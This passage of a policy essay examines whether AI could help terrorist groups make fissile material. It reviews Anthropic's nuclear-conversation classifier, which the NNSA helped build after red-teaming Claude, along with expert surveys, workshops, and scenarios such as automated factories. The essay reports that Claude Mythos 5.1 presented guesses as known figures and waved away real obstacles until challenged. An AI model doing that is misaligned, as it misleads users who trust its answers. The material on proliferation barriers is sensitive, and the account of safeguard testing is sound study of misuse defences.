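The government also has good reason to keep the scores secret. Terrorists could use a high score to choose a model, and detailed marks to learn which of its answers were correct. Outsiders must therefore trust the testers without knowing whether the tests covered enrichment and reprocessing or mainly weapon design.

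### The classifier for nuclear conversations

Anthropic has publicly described one tool from the partnership, a classifier it announced in August 2025. The program separates worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude, then drew up a list of signs that distinguish the two kinds of conversation. The NNSA wrote the list in a form it could share with people who had no access to classified information.

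Anthropic built the classifier from this list and tested it on artificial conversations modelled on examples from the NNSA. This let the agency protect its secrets and the company protect its users' privacy. The NNSA checked whether the classifier labelled the conversations correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial test prompts.

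The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful examples and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it labeled the other 5.2% of harmful examples benign. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

All the errors were missed harmful examples, so harmful examples must have made up about 73% of the test set (the 3.8% overall error rate divided by the 5.2% miss rate). If the set had about 300 examples, only about 80 were harmless. Making no mistakes on 80 harmless examples is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%.

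As with searches of trade records, even a low false-alarm rate matters in real use. If one in 1,000 nuclear conversations is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about nine in ten of its flags will be false alarms.

Anthropic found false alarms when it began using the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East. Another Anthropic system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught harmful test questions from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. This result is better evidence than the artificial set, but the announcement gives no example of a real attempt to misuse Claude.

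The list of warning signs is not public, so outsiders can't tell how well the classifier covers the production of fissile material. The classifier measures what users are trying to do. A worrying question may get a useless answer, so a count of flagged conversations would show something about demand for nuclear help but very little about uplift.

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum held workshops on nuclear security in 2025, which it describes in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026).

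### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the exercise proves little. *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025), published in Wired in October 2025, reports her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise "both a magic trick and security theater".

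The argument is strong as a warning about interpreting test results. If the NNSA gets nothing dangerous from a model, the reason may be that the model's training did not cover the relevant facts. The result would then not show whether the testers asked the right questions or whether the protections work. It would still be mildly reassuring about that model, because a group that used it would get no secrets either, but not about a later model with better data or stronger reasoning.

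Khlaaf's argument is weaker for fissile material production, where secrets may not be the main obstacle. Iraq's engineers started from unclassified Manhattan Project data, and Kemp thinks nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. If public information is enough to start with, a model trained only on it could still save a group time by explaining that information and finding mistakes. AI models have also begun to solve mathematical problems that no person had solved, so they can now do more than repeat what they have read.

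Anthropic partly answered the objection in its August announcement, arguing that as models become more capable, it has to keep watching whether they give users dangerous technical knowledge. That is a sensible reason to build a classifier before anyone needs it, but it doesn't address the complaint that a reassuring test result may only reflect gaps in the training data.

### What question-and-answer tests miss

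Developers test models much more thoroughly on biology than on nuclear questions, so biology gives the best evidence of how far exam scores can differ from practical usefulness. On a set of difficult virology questions, human experts averaged 22% and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. But when Anthropic asked biology experts to rate the model's help with a whole project from 0 to 4, the median rating was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading specialist's.

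The same experts found mistakes that would be serious in a plant. Mythos 5.1 sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten, presented guesses as known figures, and told users that real practical obstacles would not be a problem, changing its answer only when challenged. Users who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, but others kept working from them, as a group without engineers would.

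In contrast, another Anthropic exercise suggests that AI can make up for much of a gap in specialist knowledge, at least when trained scientists are writing a plan rather than carrying it out. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease and three did not. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

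Running a plant also requires getting many things right in a row. Someone who relied on advice that was right 70% of the time, o1's score on the harder questions, would get ten independent decisions right only about 3% of the time. Engineers can notice a mistake and try again, so the true odds of eventual success are better, but each attempt takes time and equipment. When a machine stops working, identifying the problem is often most of the job. A multiple-choice score doesn't show how well a model would help with that, because each question already identifies the problem and lists the possible answers.

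Hands-on trials could measure this better. In biology, researchers can have volunteers practise laboratory skills on harmless organisms, with and without AI, and count how many succeed. Anthropic said in its Opus 4.5 card that it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory, and that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge. Most of the experts surveyed thought tacit knowledge was important, but some thought people overstated it as a barrier.

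A direct nuclear equivalent would require uranium and an enrichment plant, and would teach volunteers what governments want to keep from them. Researchers could instead ask beginners to build and maintain demanding but harmless industrial equipment, with and without an AI adviser. This trial would need no secret information and would measure whether AI can provide the kind of help that Libya's technicians lacked. It would have to run for months to include breakdowns that appear only after long use, and it still would not involve uranium, thousands of machines or the need to hide.

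## What experts conclude and where they disagree

Most published conclusions about AI and fissile material rest on specialists' judgement because nobody has tested the question in a trial. The main survey of their views found that AI would make nuclear programmes more efficient but would not open them to newcomers. Other analysts expect AI to weaken the barriers to a bomb, but they are mostly writing about states. Hardly anyone has examined whether AI could help a terrorist group make its own fissile material.

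### A survey that found efficiency but not access

Bajema and Zarka (2025) report in *Revolution or Evolution?* on a year-long study, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, of AI and weapons of mass destruction. They began with a literature review and interviews, then wrote a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Experts from government, universities and industry discussed the answers and sketched scenarios at a workshop. Respondents answered only the parts they knew about, so each nuclear question received between 20 and 42 answers. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

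The respondents thought AI could help optimise enrichment and find faults in it, but that scarce data and the complexity of the process would limit the help. They thought models that generate text and designs would help modestly with enrichment equipment. Bajema and Zarka sum up the nuclear findings as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They argue that AI cannot produce enriched uranium or plutonium or replace hands-on learning, and does not greatly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear programme.

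Many of the experts interviewed said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. On this view, AI mainly helps people who already have skill and resources, because they can recognise a wrong answer and act on a right one. This is a fair warning about novices but too strong as a general rule. Iraq's centrifuge team struggled until German engineers helped it, and then built a working design.

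Efficiency gains can also widen access. Suppose a plant needs 60 skilled people and a group can find only 40. A tool that lets each of them do 50% more work would put the plant within the group's reach. Bajema and Zarka list smaller manufacturing sites, lower staff costs and the elimination of detectable waste among the forces bringing AI into nuclear programmes. All of these would matter more to a non-state group than to a rich state, but Bajema and Zarka do not estimate how large these gains might be.

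Bajema and Zarka add that a group must want to make a nuclear weapon as well as be able to. Their experts said that most non-state groups stick to methods they know, and that conventional weapons are usually much easier to get and use. Even one exception would matter, though, and Aum Shinrikyo is the obvious example, since it spent heavily on weapons that nobody in the cult had made before.

The study has a five-to-ten-year horizon, but its respondents were judging models from 2025 or earlier. If AI's software ability, as measured by METR, kept doubling every four months, it has grown about thirteenfold in the fifteen months since the study came out. AI has progressed more slowly on physical work, so this growth does not mean the respondents were wrong about enrichment.

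Bajema and Zarka assumed that AI needs large volumes of relevant training data, which most proliferators could not get. This part of the study has held up worst. A lack of data is now less of an obstacle to designing parts, as the stent study suggests, though it still hinders the repair of broken machines. The study's warning about convincing but false answers has held up better, because biology experts found serious errors of this kind in Claude Mythos 5.1 a year later.

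Bajema and Zarka also said their conclusion could change, because AI's role might expand dramatically if robots could do hands-on work, if models mastered the basic laws of physics and chemistry, or if AI began to advance science by itself. AI has since started making discoveries in mathematics, but nobody has publicly reported a comparable one in enrichment.

### Workshops that covered only theft and sabotage

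In the second half of 2025, the VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum brought AI developers and nuclear security experts together for two online meetings and several consultations, which the Forum funded (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*). The participants asked which AI abilities would most help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. They expected AI to help mainly with choosing a target and planning, since a model can quickly combine large amounts of public information. Some doubted that this was new, because older software can also sift through a lot of data.

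The workshops did not consider whether a group could make fissile material. Case Lackner and Kara write that experts generally see access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck, and that guarded facilities hold most of it. Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) explains that studying weapons development would have required extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The participants therefore discussed matters "upstream from weapons development", meaning the security of existing material and facilities, but not enrichment or reprocessing, which are also upstream.

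This was a practical starting point, since AI companies can discuss protecting facilities without learning how to make a bomb. But the assumption that groups must steal their material then shaped the advice. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that because the bottleneck is material rather than knowledge, testing and strengthening security at facilities may make more sense than focusing on what AI models can do. This reasoning holds only if groups cannot produce material themselves. If they could, knowledge would be part of the bottleneck, and better-guarded stores would not stop them.

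The workshops therefore do not support Bajema and Zarka's conclusion about production. Their participants might well have agreed with it, but nobody asked them.

### Analysts who expect the barriers to weaken

Allison and Herzog, whose model compares concealment with detection, expect more from AI. They think language models may guide decisions about enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, and that in the worst case a leading language model could rival a team of weapon designers within a few years. With 3D printing, AI might also help countries make parts they can't now get because of export controls.

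Bajema and Zarka expect AI to have less effect on nuclear weapons than on chemical or biological ones, partly because nuclear work has less in common with the commercial work that drives AI forward. Allison and Herzog argue that this difference will not slow AI down much. They say that although no company has a reason to develop a program for bomb-makers, companies have every reason to build models that are good at mathematics, coding and science in general, and such models also learn the skills relevant to nuclear weapons.

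Events since 2025 favour Allison and Herzog on design, because a general-purpose model beat a specialised engineering program at improving the stent. Bajema and Zarka's argument is still strong for equipment, because the machines and materials of an enrichment plant have not become ordinary consumer products as AI has.

*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in June 2026. It followed a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in California that April. Herzog and colleagues write that AI may eventually help potential proliferators past bottlenecks to building a bomb. They cite Allison and Herzog's research for this claim. Stephen Herzog is an author of both works, so the article repeats the earlier warning without adding independent evidence.

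*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles for how people should govern AI, one of which is that AI must never erode the barriers against using nuclear weapons. The meeting's secretariat adopted them after the discussions. The principles do not record how many participants thought AI would help anyone make fissile material, so the size of the meeting is not evidence on that question.

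These warnings concern states, or "proliferators" in general, and one of Allison and Herzog's main arguments fits states better than non-state groups. They argue that countries will find it easy to adopt AI because they already have people who use it, and they compare these people with Ukraine's drone racers, who became the core of its military drone operations. A terrorist group could also recruit skilled AI users. But the drone racers joined a national war effort that already had money, factories and foreign support, while a group would have to find most of those for itself.

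| Source | Whom it concerns | View on making fissile material | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajema and Zarka | States and groups | AI improves efficiency but leaves the main barriers in place | Survey, interviews and workshop |
| Case Lackner and Kara | Malicious actors, including groups | Not examined; they treat access to existing material as the bottleneck | Meetings and consultations |
| Allison and Herzog | States | AI lowers the barriers, within limits set by materials | Literature and a mathematical model |
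| Herzog and colleagues | Potential proliferators | AI may eventually help them past bottlenecks | Allison and Herzog's article |

Diplomats have paid little attention to whether AI could help non-state groups produce fissile material. According to Herzog and colleagues, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed specific language on AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft.

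### How much weight these judgements can bear

The experts on the two sides are closely connected. Natasha Bajema and Stephen Herzog both work at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, which organised the Asilomar meeting and helped to found the VCDNP, where Mara Zarka and Sarah Case Lackner work. They still disagree honestly, but they probably know the same specialists and read the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected experts.

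The survey is also small. Even a random sample of 20 to 42 people would have a margin of error of about 15 to 22 percentage points, and this sample was not random. Bajema and Zarka sought people who advise or support governments because they considered much of the literature speculative. Secret information may make these people's answers better, but readers cannot check it. The published overview gives no numbers for what "most respondents" thought, and it does not separate their answers about enrichment by states from their answers about enrichment by non-state groups.

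Experts have had no chance to learn from their mistakes on this question, because no non-state group is known to have attempted enrichment, with or without AI. On related questions, they have been wrong in both directions. Foreign specialists underestimated Iraq's use of an old enrichment method, and Graham Allison twice overestimated the chance of nuclear terrorism.

Specialists are more reliable on narrower questions. People who have run a centrifuge plant know which faults are hard to diagnose and whether written advice would have helped, while people who test AI models know how often the models confidently give wrong answers. Together they could identify the steps where AI would help a beginner least, which would help governments decide what to guard. They could not reliably estimate a group's chance of success from that list.

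A better survey would ask separately about states and non-state groups, and about each step of production. It would also ask experts to predict when AI will be able to do specific harmless tasks of similar difficulty, so that later results would show which experts to believe.

### Whether a group could ever do it

Most of these judgements cover ten years at most, so even confident ones are weak evidence about whether a group could ever produce fissile material.

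Even a process that wasted nothing would need about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to get the uranium-235 in one significant quantity.

In theory, enriching uranium takes very little energy. The minimum depends only on the temperature and on how thoroughly the isotopes are mixed. For one significant quantity, with the waste level used earlier, it is about a third of a kilowatt-hour, which an electric kettle uses in ten minutes. Modern centrifuges need roughly a million times as much. No known method comes near this minimum, and perhaps none ever will. But the size and difficulty of today's plants come from engineering, and no law of nature rules out smaller, simpler ones.

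The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world with no natural barrier to making nuclear weapons. In this "easy nukes" thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard realises in the 1930s that a nuclear bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban all nuclear physics, or try to eliminate glass, metal or sources of electric current. Societies might break up into factions and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. The economist Robin Hanson, who quotes the story in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is moving in this direction and warns against relying too heavily on stronger government as the answer.

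Bostrom's story shows how much depends on fissile material being hard to make, but it is not evidence that making it could become easy. AI could discover a simple method only if one exists, and decades of work on enrichment in dozens of countries have not revealed one. That is a reason to doubt that one exists, though a weaker reason now that AI has begun to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

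Producing fissile material would not have to become as easy as building Bostrom's hypothetical bomb for a group to succeed. Kemp estimated that a state could produce it with as little as a few dozen technicians and $20 million, so a group might succeed if something supplied the industry, protection or experience that those states already had. The most plausible candidates are automated factories, a new compact production method, control of territory and a state sponsor. With some of these, though, the group would no longer be non-state in any useful sense.

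### Automated factories

A factory that could turn a design into tested, working machines without skilled staff would remove one of the largest obstacles to a centrifuge plant. Robots are still far from this. The system that packed car parts for Mercedes-Benz in 2026 failed in about half its attempts to sweep rubbish into a dustpan. But robots are improving quickly, and nothing suggests that skilled manual work will always be beyond them.

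A group could order parts from someone else's automated factory, but the owner would then have a record of each one. Most of the parts for Libya's centrifuges got past export controls because they came from many workshops in many countries, and customs officers had to judge them by their crates and paperwork. Software could compare digital designs from many factories far more easily, if the factory owners agreed to share them or governments required it.

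A group that owned a general automated factory would have some of the industrial ability of a small country. It would still be fully non-state, with no territory, legal protection or official status. General automated manufacturing could therefore change whether terrorist groups can produce fissile material, but they would still have to find tonnes of uranium and keep an industrial site secret for long enough to use it.

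A group with a factory able to build centrifuges could probably make large numbers of drones or other conventional weapons much sooner. Automation would make those weapons cheaper too, which would strengthen Bajema and Zarka's point about competition from easier weapons.

### A new compact method

If a few people could enrich uranium in an ordinary building with easily obtained equipment, a group as clearly non-state as Aum Shinrikyo could do it without a government or an industrial base. This is the development that would most directly overturn the assumption that terrorists have to steal fissile material.

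A company or government would probably find such a method first, since it would have the best models, uranium to experiment with and people who could build the equipment. American law would restrict the details, but secrets can leak, as when A. Q. Khan took Urenco's designs to Pakistan. Once AI models able to find the method were widely available, a group might be able to find it without a leak. Partly because of risks like this, Allison and Herzog want export controls to cover powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

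Even then, the group would have to make the method work. Experts have spent decades developing SILEX, a laser enrichment method, and it still has no commercial plant, so a discovery would have to be much simpler to help amateurs. The group would also need at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium, more than seventeen times the most that Aum could have got from its hollow in Australia.

### Control of territory

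A group that ruled a large area could build a plant to produce fissile material where outside police couldn't search it. It could tax people, order engineers to work and import goods through its own border posts. Islamic State had many of these advantages when it held Mosul.

But it lost the city after about three years, and even South Africa's unusually fast programme took five. AI might matter more to such a group than to one hiding in a city, because saving a year or two could let it finish before losing its land. But enemies would already be watching the territory and could bomb any plant they found, as Israel did in Iraq and Syria.

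A group that governed territory would still be a non-state actor under Resolution 1540, because it would lack a state's lawful authority. In the ways that matter for running an enrichment plant, however, it would be a government. Its success would mainly show that AI had made production possible for weak and unrecognised states, which is close to what Allison and Herzog already expect. It would not show that terrorists without territory could do the same.

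### A state sponsor

If a state gave a group fissile material, the group would not have produced it. Bunn's reason for doubting that a hostile state would hand over a weapon also applies to material. If the state supplied the plant, the uranium and the experts, this would be a state programme, and AI would help it in the same way as any other state programme.

A host that offered only shelter is a harder case. Afghanistan's government sheltered al-Qaeda but had no centrifuge engineers to offer. If AI could replace enough of those engineers, a host would only have to leave the group alone for several years. The group would not be fully non-state, because it would have a government's protection, but that government might never have decided to build a bomb and might not know that the group was trying to. Threats of retaliation can deter a government from sheltering such a group, as the fall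 of the Taliban in 2001 showed, but only if the government knows what the group is doing.
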